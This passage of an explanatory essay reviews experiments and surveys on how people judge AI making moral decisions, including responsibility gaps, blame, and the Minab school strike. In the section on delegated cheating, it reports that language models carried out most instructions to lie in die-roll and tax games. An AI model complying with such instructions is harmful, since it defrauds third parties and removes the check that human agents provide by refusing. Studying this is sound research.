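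The second experiment (1,030 participants) added dilemmas about helping. In one, a woman must choose between spending a week building houses for charity and spending it with her lonely mother, who is recovering from an operation. Participants trusted the utilitarian adviser less here too, but only because they disagreed with the advice. In the dilemmas about harmful sacrifice, some distrust remained after adjusting for disagreement. Participants also found utilitarian advice less surprising from an AI than from a human.

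The last two experiments did not reveal which advisers were AI. In the larger one, 377 people read about an armed man who will blow up an office unless James kills a colleague. One adviser always recommended the killing and one always rejected it. Another accepted it only to save a thousand people instead of five, and a fourth changed its answer only when James became Julie. Told that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5 percent picked the consistent utilitarian as the likeliest, about twice the rate that guessing would produce. They trusted the adviser who always rejected the killing most, and more of them picked it as the likeliest human than picked any other. (The smaller experiment, with 189 people, had no consistent utilitarian, and participants thought the erratic adviser likeliest to be an AI.)

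People in Britain expect AI to be utilitarian and distrust advisers who recommend harmful sacrifices, but these two findings don't explain the whole objection. If they did, an AI that rejected the sacrifice would have lost most of its disadvantage, and it didn't. Participants still trusted it less than a human who gave the same advice. In the second experiment's harmful dilemmas, after the adjustment for agreement, the gap between human and AI was even larger for rule-based advice than for utilitarian advice.

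Myers and Everett have a partial answer. Participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident that they would agree with it next time than participants who agreed with a human's advice, as if the AI had got lucky. Feeling may also matter, because a person who refuses to smother a baby seems to care about the baby, and people may not draw that conclusion about a machine that gives the same answer. The two explanations would then combine, with people expecting cold choices from machines because they think machines have no feelings.

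Another complaint is that machines treat everyone as an average case. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this "uniqueness neglect" in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They found that people who considered themselves more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the care was personalized, when it was for somebody else, or when the AI only supported a human's decision. The worry fits Calvin Alexander's situation well, but it doesn't explain the CompNet and HealthComp results well, because those participants were judging decisions about strangers.

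### Does a smarter machine seem more moral?

If agency matters, people should think better of machines as machines become more capable. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) tested this in nine studies with 3,895 participants. In one study, people read about either a man called Tom or a system called OmegaAI. Each started with very low intelligence and became far more intelligent after a breakthrough. On a 7-point scale, perceived morality rose by about 0.2 points for Tom and about 1.1 points for OmegaAI.

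People might have meant only that a smarter machine would know more about morality, so in later studies the researchers defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral knowledge and moral motivation (avoiding harm, helping others and being fair). The intelligence boost raised perceived moral knowledge more than perceived motivation, but motivation still rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. The boost also raised trust in OmegaAI by about two points but barely changed trust in Tom.

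The inference about motivation is risky. According to what philosophers of AI call the *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Myers and Everett acknowledge that today's more capable models tend to agree more with human moral intuitions, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, so a capable model without that training might not share those intuitions. Some participants may also have sensed a risk, since people in the final study expected the boost to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous.

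These results suggest that perceived coldness alone does not explain people's objections. Participants learned nothing about OmegaAI's feelings, yet they came to think it would care more about avoiding harm. They were not asked whether it should make parole decisions, and they might have trusted it more while still wanting a human to decide.

### Different standards for humans and machines

People may expect a machine to be utilitarian without wanting it to be. In the mine-train experiments, people blamed robots for doing nothing, which suggests that they sometimes do want it. But Kneer and Viehoff, cited in *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026), found that when resources were scarce, people were more likely to say that an AI should put fairness ahead of total welfare than that a human should.

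Chen and Xie gave the mine dilemma to 1,002 American adults. For a repairman, 71.1 percent thought it permissible to divert the train toward one miner, and the share was the same for a repair robot. When participants were also told that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, the share fell to 61.8 percent. When asked whether it was permissible for the engineers to program the robot to divert the train, 62.9 percent said yes.

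Mentioning the robot's programmers does not make it any less able to feel, so a theory about machine minds has trouble explaining the drop, unless people think that a programmed robot has less agency of its own. Perhaps people apply stricter rules to someone who plans a death in advance than to someone who has to choose in an emergency. The drop is only about nine points and the result needs to be replicated, but it suggests that opinions about a machine partly depend on which humans people associate with it.

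### If AI comes to seem more feeling

Impressions of machine minds can change. According to *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), people attribute more mind to a robot after imagining others treating it kindly. A friendly manner may not be enough to change these impressions, though. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, describes an experiment by Zhang and Zhao in which 447 people in China chatted with a warm or a businesslike chatbot before it answered a moral dilemma. The warm style did not by itself make the chatbot seem more capable of moral emotion. People attributed more moral emotion to the warm chatbot when little was at stake, but more to the businesslike one in life-or-death cases.

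If people object because machines lack feeling, a machine they believed could feel as much as Dr. Jones would gain about 0.7 points in the failed-surgery case, which is most of the gap between the two. The uncanny valley might cancel some of that gain. If people object because machines lack agency, more feeling would change little, and people would come to accept machines as they saw them plan, reason and tell right from wrong. That hasn't happened yet with cars. In Dong and colleagues' 2025 experiments, people generally attributed more moral agency to the human driver than to the AI.

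If people mainly fear cold calculation, an AI's choices should matter more to them than its manner. They would still distrust an AI that spoke tenderly but recommended smothering the baby, and they might slowly come to trust an unfeeling one that reliably refused. This may vary by country, because Zhang and Zhao's participants attributed slightly *more* moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted one death to save several people. If people instead want someone who can answer for a mistake, they would still object to a machine that seemed as tender as any doctor.

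## Do people object because no one would be answerable?

If Dr. Jones decides to operate and Jason dies, the boy's parents can ask the doctor why. They can complain to a medical board, sue, or be angry with someone who will feel their anger. They have none of these options with HealthComp, whatever its tone of voice. People who object to machines making moral decisions may have this lack of accountability in mind, and philosophers were writing about it more than a decade before Bigman and Gray's experiments.

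### The responsibility gap

A *responsibility gap* is a harm for which we cannot fairly hold anyone responsible because a machine made the choice. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004. The philosopher John Danaher explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that when an ordinary machine goes wrong, we trace the error to the designer, or sometimes to the owner or operator, because they control how the machine behaves. But a machine that learns from experience may do something that nobody programmed. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* points out that fair blame normally requires some ability to predict and control what happens. With learning machines, people may have too little of either. Matthias thought society must therefore either use such machines and accept that some of the harm they do will be nobody's fault, or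 give up the machines along with their benefits.

In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons. He imagined an autonomous aircraft bombing soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned that it could make choices they had not foreseen, and the commander could not control it once it was in the air. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting a war justly requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

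Danaher added a claim about psychology in 2016. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* lays out the argument roughly as follows:

1. A self-learning, autonomous system cannot be morally responsible for what it does.
2. Sometimes no programmer, user or owner is justly to blame for it either.
3. So there can be harms for which nobody is justly to blame.
4. When an agent causes harm, people want to hold somebody responsible and punish them.

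Together these produce a *retribution gap*, in which people look for someone to punish and no suitable person exists. Danaher worried that they would punish the wrong person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, mention a possible example. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death.

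### Who could answer for Jason?

"Responsibility" covers several things, and a machine may threaten only some of them. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps. There may be nobody who deserves blame (a culpability gap), nobody who can explain the decision to those it affected (a moral accountability gap), or no official who can justify it to the public (a public accountability gap). The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, arises before anything goes wrong, when the people building or using a system do not see preventing harm as their job or are unable to prevent it.

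To see how these can differ, suppose that HealthComp was trained on records of thousands of operations, few of them on children, and so overestimated Jason's chances. The engineers followed accepted practice, the hospital's managers bought a system with a better record than their own doctors had, and the surgeon operated competently. Each has a decent excuse, so it is hard to say whom the parents should *blame*.

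Perhaps no one could *explain* the decision. The surgeon can tell the parents what HealthComp decided but not why. The engineers can describe how they trained it but might be unable to say what determined this particular decision. If a public inquiry questions the hospital, it may get the same answers. Nobody was responsible for checking, before the first operation, whether the records included enough children.

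*Paying* is the easiest part, because a court or an insurer can make the hospital compensate the family without finding anyone at fault, as the law already does with some dangerous products. Compensation would still leave the parents without an explanation.

### Do designers and commanders stay responsible?

Many philosophers think that Matthias excuses people too easily. One reply reviewed in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* is that gaps will appear only if designers choose to allow them, and that designers should take responsibility for their creations in advance. Another is that people who deploy a system they neither understand nor control are responsible because they chose to deploy it. On this view, the unpredictability that Matthias treats as an excuse counts against the hospital, because it knew that it could not predict what HealthComp would do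 and used the system anyway.

This second reply is weaker when the system was deployed carefully. If the hospital had tested HealthComp on children and found that it saved more of them than doctors did, using it would not have been reckless, and a rare fatal error might be nobody's fault. The same is true when a careful surgeon has bad luck. Since some harm is blameless whether a person or a machine decides, anyone arguing for a special gap has to show that machines add to such harm.

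The other three gaps look more like institutional failures. A hospital can keep records of what a system relied on, appoint someone to check it, and give the parents a person to question. In war, according to an expert interviewed by Fortune (2026), the law already requires that "the person has to be accountable" at any level of automation. That rule establishes who should answer, but its effect depends on how well an inquiry enforces it.

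Kraaijeveld replies in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that wanting to punish someone does not justify doing it when a machine caused the harm, so the sensible response is to restrain the desire. Danaher later came to welcome some of these gaps. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients will do something terrible either way. Handing the choice to a machine might spare the doctor a burden that no one deserves, though the parents of the patient who dies may disagree.

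### Where people put the blame

Danaher's fourth premise is a claim about what people want, so experiments can test it. People seem to sometimes withhold blame from a machine, sometimes shift the blame to the humans around it, and sometimes want to punish the machine anyway.

Feier and colleagues review earlier findings that people are less outraged when an algorithm discriminates by race or sex than when a human does. In other experiments they review, people assigned less fault for wrongdoing to an AI than to a human, and less to a human monitoring an AI than to one working without an AI. But the students in Zhang's trolley experiment blamed the AI more than the railway worker. Whether people blame machines more or less than humans evidently depends on the scenario.

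*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* presented Sparrow's autonomous weapon case to participants in all three countries it studied. They were quite willing to hold the system responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not attribute mental states to them and did not expect the punishment to deter anything or give anyone their just deserts.

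Many ordinary people therefore do not seem to share the first premise of the argument for a gap, that machines cannot be responsible. This matters in practice because people who blame a machine can end up blaming its owners less, and only the owners can apologize, pay or change anything.

### Getting off more lightly

Feier and colleagues tested whether delegating to a machine protects the person who delegates. In 2019 they had 149 people at a German university solve ten logic puzzles in five minutes. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For about half, the agent was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm programmed to make errors as often as the participants did. The computer drew one answer at random, and a third person received extra money only if that answer was right.

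The third person could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (4 euros), stating in advance what they would do in each possible case. The averages were as follows:

| Whose answer counted | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|
| Own, when a human agent was available | +20.28 | +7.29 |
| Human agent's | +20.94 | +8.26 |
| Own, when an algorithm was available | +23.78 | +8.53 |
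| Algorithm's | +27.00 | +12.96 |

After a failure, people who had delegated to the algorithm received about 44 cents more in tips (4.43 units) than people who had relied on themselves, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). Delegating to a human brought no detectable advantage. Tips after a failure were still positive on average, so "escaping punishment" here means getting a larger tip.

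The evidence for a difference between humans and machines is weaker than it looks. The paper reports a test within each group but no test of the difference between them. The printed figures imply that the advantage of delegating was about 3.5 units larger with the algorithm than with the human, with a standard error of about 2.7. Chance would produce a difference that large roughly one time in five. Delegating to the algorithm also brought 3.22 extra units after a *success*, though that too could be chance. The evaluators may simply have liked the decision to use the algorithm, regardless of the outcome.

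Participants did not appear to exploit any of this. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56 percent did, compared with 46 percent of those who could delegate to a human, but the difference was not reliable. Participants were more likely to delegate if they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

### Cheating without giving the order

A machine can also make it easier for people to do wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments, most of them using a game in which participants see ten die rolls and report each one, earning from one cent for a reported 1 up to six cents for a reported 6. In the first experiment, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or had a program report for them. Of those who used the program, some gave it a rule for each number, some picked a set of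 example reports for it to learn from, and some set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95 percent of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. The figure fell to about 75 percent with explicit rules, 50 percent with examples and 15 percent with the dial. In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost identically.

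The last figure depends on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the most accurate one as honest, so someone who turned it at random would have seemed honest about 14 percent of the time. The overall pattern also appeared when they measured how far the reports exceeded the rolls, so it does not depend on this definition. Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to deniability. Turning a dial toward profit only expresses a goal, whereas a person plainly orders a lie by writing "if the die shows 1, report 6".

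Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the agent is a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a later experiment with a 35 percent tax that went to the Red Cross, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income than they told human agents to declare (82.9 percent against 85.0 percent).

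Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95 percent of them in the die game and 60 percent in the tax game. Those models are now old, and an explicit prohibition at the end of the instructions greatly reduced their compliance. Still, an employer who replaces a human subordinate with an obedient program loses someone who could refuse an order and later testify about who gave it.

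In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants did not detectably penalize partners for choosing to hand their decisions to a language model. Participants who faced a model were about equally generous whether their partner had chosen to let it decide or it had taken over at random (0.53 against 0.55 on an index of prosocial behavior).

### The human who decides in name only

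Giving a human the final decision, as Virginia's parole law does, ensures that there is always someone who can be asked to explain it. But asking is of little use if that person had only thirty seconds to decide and saw only the machine's summary.

The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they could not have prevented, protecting the company that built the system or the officials who set the pace of work. The experiments in which people assigned *less* fault to humans who monitored an AI seem to conflict with this, but both may happen, since readers of a vignette have no stake in the outcome, while an organization under investigation may badly need someone to blame.

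Giving a person the final decision restores accountability only if that person has time, some information that did not come from the machine, and real permission to say no. Someone without that permission is there mainly to take the blame. Louisiana's board members had that permission while TIGER was advisory, so it is fair to hold those who simply followed the score accountable.

### The school in Minab

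On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and found reasonable grounds to believe that it was a war crime. Other counts differ, and early reports, including one in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gave at least 175 dead.

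The US military was choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and recommends what to strike. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Bloomberg published the fullest account of what went wrong, drawing on people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labeled the school a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven recommended it as a target. Some staff at US Central Command trusted the recommendations too much. Work that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes, and specialists in civilian harm, whose team had lost staff, never assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

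Officials have said much less. President Trump told reporters on March 7 that the strike was "done by Iran", but ProPublica noted that he gave no evidence. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the matter was under investigation. By June Trump was saying it had not been "on purpose", according to Amnesty International USA, and a Senate committee had voted to limit Hegseth's travel money until the findings came out. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also described this plan. On November 26, three weeks after the elections, the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

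Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. The platform also runs Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played, but that its use did not violate company policy because a human makes the final decision (The Next Web, *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude did not draw up target lists (*Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon*). David Petraeus, a retired general, also believes that a human made the decision, though this is only his personal assessment.

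Even if they are right that a human decided, that person may not have been able to catch the mistake. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. But reviewers with outdated information and no older pictures to compare would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The Decoder describes an even more basic failure, in which the military missed a note identifying a target as a school. If the person who approved the strike saw only an old label and had a few minutes, then the fact that a human decided explains almost nothing about how the mistake happened.

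Based on what has been made public so far, Minab is not a good example of Matthias's gap. The stale record, depleted team and hurried review can all be explained without an unpredictable learning machine, and people were in charge of all three. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 passengers, with no AI involved. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterward, rather than in whether a human or a machine decides. Someone apparently did check, but the Pentagon has not released the findings, which leaves a gap in public accountability that software did not create. The findings could still change this assessment, for instance by showing that Maven ranked the site highly for reasons no one can reconstruct.

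### A cause of the objection, or a reason for it?

There is little evidence that people marked CompNet down because they foresaw cases like this. Bigman and Gray's ratings of agency and experience do not measure whether participants thought anyone would answer for the machine's mistakes. The experiments on blame mostly measure what people think after a machine has acted, not whether they think it should have had the decision. Feier and colleagues suspected that blame might explain why people in earlier experiments were reluctant to let algorithms handle tasks that affect others. But their own participants delegated to the algorithm at least as readily as to a human, so there was no reluctance for blame to explain.

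Chen and Xie's mine experiment is even some evidence against this explanation. Mentioning the engineers who programmed the robot lowered approval, but it should have raised approval if people mainly wanted someone to answer for the robot. Across 100 uses of AI, an expected loss of accountability does predict opposition, but this is only a correlation, and people who dislike a use of AI may expect every kind of harm from it. A direct test would give everyone the parole vignette and vary only whether anyone answers for CompNet. In one version, a named official would sign each decision, explain it to the prisoner and face a court if it was wrong. In the other, no one would. If adding the official closed most of the gap between CompNet and the committee, lack of accountability would be a large part of why people object.

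A lack of accountability is a reason to object however that test comes out. Prisoners have a claim to an explanation and a chance to correct errors, whether or not survey participants were thinking of it, and the delegation experiments suggest that people behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. But this reason is much weaker against a system whose owners can explain its decisions and must correct its mistakes, and it applies equally to a human parole board that votes in secret and gives no reasons.

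## Which decisions do people want kept for humans?

Decisions about parole, spinal surgery, drone strikes and runaway trolleys are a small sample of those a machine might make. Researchers picked them because they expected people to object, so the results show little about where people stop objecting. Finding that boundary requires having people rate a long list of cases on the same scale. Two American surveys from 2025 did this, one for jobs and one for particular uses of AI.

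### Jobs, for today's AI and for a better one

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each participant read standard descriptions of ten randomly chosen jobs. They said whether AI, with its current capabilities, should help workers with the core tasks of each job, and whether it should take over those tasks completely. Then they answered again while imagining an AI that outperforms humans at the core tasks and costs much less.

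With current AI, a majority supported full automation for 30.0 percent of the occupations. When the AI was described as better and cheaper, this rose to 58.3 percent, or about 266 more occupations. Friis and Riley use this change to separate *performance-based objections*, which fade once people read that the AI is better than humans, from *principle-based objections*, which remain however well the AI performs. They conclude that most resistance depends on how capable people think AI is, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*.

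Friis and Riley also wrote a seven-item scale of *moral repugnance*, the belief that using AI in a job is wrong in itself. One item is "No matter how advanced AI becomes, this job should remain off-limits to machines", and another is about whether participants would feel betrayed to find AI in use. Scores run from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They classed a job as repugnant to automate only if the whole 95 percent confidence interval around its average score was above 4.

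About 12 percent of occupations met that standard. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post about the working paper, lists scores from both ends of the scale. Clergy scored 5.91, childcare workers 5.86, marriage and family therapists 5.64, administrative law judges 5.62 and athletes 5.52. Transportation planners scored 2.38 and file clerks 2.17.

Friis and Riley describe the off-limits jobs as a narrow subset, which is true of the 12 percent of occupations that counted as repugnant but overstates public support for AI. Even when the AI was better and cheaper, using it lacked majority support in 42 percent of occupations. At least 30 percent of all occupations therefore lacked majority support without counting as repugnant.

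The 12 percent also depends on the size of the survey, which collected only about 25 ratings per job. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 1.5, a job would need an average of about 4.6 to qualify, and a job with a true average of 4.3 would usually be placed in the ambivalent group. With more participants, some jobs would probably have moved out of that group in each direction.

The design may also have exaggerated how much performance matters. Everyone rated the same job twice, and only the AI's quality and price changed between ratings. Bigman and Gray's participants responded to a machine's success rate when they could compare it with a doctor's, but showed no detectable response when they rated only one decision-maker. A survey that described only the better AI to half its participants might find a smaller jump.

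Someone who thinks that only a believer can hear a confession won't accept the premise that an AI could outperform a priest. Their objection is about performance, since they believe the machine can't do the core task at all, but the survey treats it as an objection of principle. People who accept the premise and still refuse give the same answers, so the scores don't distinguish the two groups.

The occupations where people resist AI tend to pay more and employ a disproportionate share of White and female workers. Friis and Riley worry that protecting these occupations would reinforce economic and racial inequality, though it would also partly reduce gender inequality. Their concern applies whether or not anyone is obliged to act on the public's wishes.

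### A hundred uses of AI

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked about specific uses of AI rather than whole jobs. Their 589 participants matched the US population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each participant considered 12 uses from a list of 100, so each use received about 70 ratings. For each use, participants ticked whichever of five qualities applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

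Thanking an AI assistant came out as the most acceptable item on the list (6.01), and letting an AI make decisions about launching nuclear bombs as the least (1.31). Here are some of the decisions in between, with the share of participants who ticked four of the qualities:

| Use of AI | Acceptability | Risky | Beneficial | Unnatural | Reduces accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, no human review | 1.85 | 91% | 20% | 50% | 62% |
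| Surgery by a robot, no doctor present | 1.90 | 96% | 28% | 63% | 49% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 29% | 46% | 72% |
| Judging small claims and civil disputes | 2.64 | 68% | 26% | 50% | 67% |
| Driving a car with no human onboard | 3.43 | 94% | 35% | 28% | 38% |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 51% | 20% | 60% |
| Traffic tickets and minor penalties | 3.70 | 55% | 56% | 25% | 52% |
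| Triage in emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 39% | 38% | 46% |
| Predicting and preventing crimes | 4.00 | 63% | 56% | 38% | 27% |

Eriksson and colleagues then predicted each use's average acceptability from the five qualities. They fitted a model to 99 of the uses, predicted the hundredth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every use. The predictions accounted for 91.4 percent of the variance in average acceptability. Predictions based only on risk and benefit accounted for 69.6 percent.

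They also fitted separate models for individuals' and organizations' uses of AI. Each weight below is the predicted change in acceptability, in points, if the share of people ticking that quality rose from 0% to 100%. Weights in parentheses could be due to chance.

| Quality | Personal uses | Uses by organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | −1.04 | −1.64 |
| Benefit | +2.72 | (+1.05) |
| Dishonesty | −1.16 | −2.27 |
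| Unnaturalness | −1.59 | −2.62 |
| Reduced accountability | (−0.11) | −0.99 |

For organizations, the prediction starts at 5.92 points. For criminal sentencing, risk subtracts 1.49, unnaturalness 1.31, dishonesty 0.89 and reduced accountability 0.61, while the small perceived benefit adds 0.21. The resulting prediction is 1.83, and the actual rating was 1.85.

Such a close fit warrants some suspicion because the same people ticked the boxes and rated the uses, so their disapproval may have influenced the ticks. To guard against this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the ticks of people who found a use acceptable with those of people who found it unacceptable, giving both groups equal weight. The qualities then explained 46.6 percent of the variance, which is still a lot but about half the headline figure. The five qualities were also selected from twelve candidates because they best predicted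 acceptability in a pilot study.

Both percentages also concern averages. Differences between uses explained only 36.7 percent of the variation in individual ratings, so people disagree a good deal about any one use.

Almost as many participants expected AI to reduce accountability in benefits decisions (60 percent) as in sentencing (62 percent), yet benefits decisions scored 1.74 points higher. A loss of accountability may make people warier of organizations using AI in general, but it can't explain why they find AI so much worse in sentencing than in benefits decisions. In the model, most of that difference comes from risk and unnaturalness.

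### Different decisions in the same field

People's support for AI in courts, hospitals and offices varies by task. Earlier research that Eriksson and colleagues review found more support for AI in welfare-to-work programs and refugee settlement than in parole decisions. In health care, people were more willing to accept AI for administrative work and assistance than for diagnosing and treating patients on its own. In Eriksson and colleagues' own survey, managing salary payments scored 4.22, deciding how much employees should earn scored 3.58, and hiring without human review scored 2.73.

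The contrast is especially clear in decisions about refugees. Settlement decisions determine where someone will live after the state has agreed to take them in, whereas asylum decisions determine whether they may stay.

Some of these gaps may come from the wording. The items on sentencing, hiring and surgery specify that no human reviews the decision or is present, while those on benefits and triage only mention "using AI", which a reader could take to mean that an official or a nurse still decides. But the asylum item doesn't rule out human review either, and it scored 2.42, so wording doesn't explain everything.

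People also seem to mind less when a human has already settled the moral question and the machine only has to apply the answer. The most direct evidence is Nyilasy and colleagues' clothing company experiment, in which participants clearly preferred a human for defining labor standards but not for enforcing them. In another of their experiments, 299 people read about a bank where either an AI or an executive made sure the company kept to ethical rules. Participants rated whether this was appropriate, on items adapted from Bigman and Gray, and whether they would bank there. The AI averaged 5.24 out of 7 on the combined ratings and the executive 4.21 (d = 0.73), and the AI also scored higher on each rating separately. People can therefore rate a machine above a human on a scale similar to the one on which CompNet scored so badly.

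The product seems to matter little. Nyilasy and colleagues had 396 Australian students read about a company that made either T-shirts, which are notorious for labor abuses, or milk, which few shoppers associate with them. Students were more willing to buy from the company with the AI enforcer for both products.

It is harder to establish whether the AI's advantage comes from its apparent lack of selfish motives. In the shoe company experiment, participants who read that the enforcer had a record of putting profit first still suspected the human more than the AI (5.34 versus 4.84 on a 7-point scale), so the experiment couldn't show what would happen if people thought both were equally selfish.

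People don't always approve of AI making decisions that mostly involve applying existing rules, such as those about traffic tickets and benefits. Eriksson's participants rated both slightly below neutral.

### Outside the United States

*Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application* (Dong, Conway and colleagues, 2026) is the widest international comparison. In each country, 500 participants rated how afraid they were of AI doctors, judges, managers, care workers, religious workers and journalists, from 0 to 100. The paper first appeared online in 2024, so the answers predate today's models.

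Average fear on a 100-point scale was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, at over 64, and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China, at under 53. People in different countries may use the scale differently, so the ranking of jobs within each country is safer evidence. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries, and AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17.

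Dong, Conway and colleagues expected fear to depend on whether AI could have the character a job demands. Participants rated how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good judge or doctor should be, and then how far AI could ever have each trait. The number of traits on which AI met the requirement explained under half a percent of the variance in individual answers about fear, but about 40 percent once the researchers averaged the answers by country and occupation. The expected pattern did not appear in China, Japan or Turkey.

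The model also substantially underestimated how much people fear AI judges. A lack of warmth, fairness or competence doesn't seem to fully explain that fear. People may also worry about whether an AI judge answers for its rulings or has the right to make them, but the survey didn't test this because neither was on its list of traits.

Americans in Friis and Riley's survey found automating the clergy about as repugnant as anything on the list, but across the 20 countries people feared AI religious workers about as little as AI journalists. Differences between countries may explain some of this gap, but I suspect the difference in questions matters more, since people can find a robot priest wrong or ridiculous without fearing it.

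Brauner and colleagues (2025) asked people in Germany about 71 AI scenarios. According to Eriksson and colleagues, perceived benefits shaped people's overall evaluations more than perceived risks did. This is closer to the American results for personal uses, where benefit had the largest weight, than to the results for organizations. However, the German scenarios mostly described what AI might do or cause, not a person's or organization's decision to use it.

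### What do the protected decisions have in common?

In the ratings, the decisions people want kept for humans are not consistently those with the highest stakes. Participants thought driverless cars slightly riskier than automated sentencing but rated them 1.6 points more acceptable. They preferred an AI that decides which emergency patients to see first over one that settles small claims, although a mistake in triage can kill someone and a mistake in small claims usually costs money. While 79 percent considered AI management of personal finances risky, it scored 4.25, on the acceptable side of neutral. Only 42 percent considered a romantic relationship with a robot risky, but it scored 1.89.

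Whether a mistake can be undone doesn't explain these ratings any better than it explained the life-support results, since nobody can undo a fatal triage decision.

The Harvard Business School AI Institute lists caregiving, emotional labor, public speaking and spiritual leadership as features common to the protected jobs. These describe clergy and therapists well, judges only loosely, and athletes hardly at all.

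People probably want some jobs kept for humans for at least two unrelated reasons. In some jobs, a human being is part of what people want. People pay to watch weightlifters even though a forklift can lift more, and they may also want a priest, a therapist or a lover to be human. Other jobs, such as judge or immigration officer, involve using power over someone who can't opt out.

Eriksson's participants described these cases differently. For the robot romance, 97 percent ticked "unnatural" and 12 percent ticked "reduces accountability". For asylum decisions, the figures were 46 and 72 percent. A robot that looks after children raised both concerns (78 and 47 percent) and was also seen as very risky. It scored 1.89.

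Only the exercise of power over someone has much to do with the moral judgments people want reserved for humans. Wanting a human opponent in a tennis match doesn't involve harm, fairness or rights. Friis and Riley's 12 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many moral decisions people want to reserve, and it could be too high or too low.

People don't always object even when AI is used to exercise power over others. Using AI to watch public spaces for crime scored 4.35, and using it to predict and prevent crimes scored exactly neutral. Most participants saw a benefit in each. Perhaps they also pictured somebody else as the target, or assumed that the police would decide what to do with the information. If they assumed the latter, Louisiana's TIGER score was at first close to what people tolerate, and moved close to what they reject once it could rule out a hearing.

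### Rating a job is not rating a judgment

Every occupation includes many tasks, and only some involve moral judgment. An administrative law judge rules on people's claims but also reads files and schedules hearings. Someone who wants to keep AI out of childcare may be thinking of holding a crying toddler rather than deciding which of two children started a fight.

Moral judgments are also part of jobs that people are willing to automate. A transportation planner may help decide which neighborhoods get safe crossings and which get truck traffic. Planning's repugnance score of 2.38 is among the lowest on the list, but participants rated a general description of the work and may not have considered those choices.

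The Harvard Business School AI Institute names fraud examiners among the jobs where AI is capable but people reject it. In Eriksson's survey, however, the rating for using AI to detect fraud in financial transactions was on the acceptable side of neutral. The difference could be because an examiner may also decide whom to accuse, or because the two surveys' questions differed.

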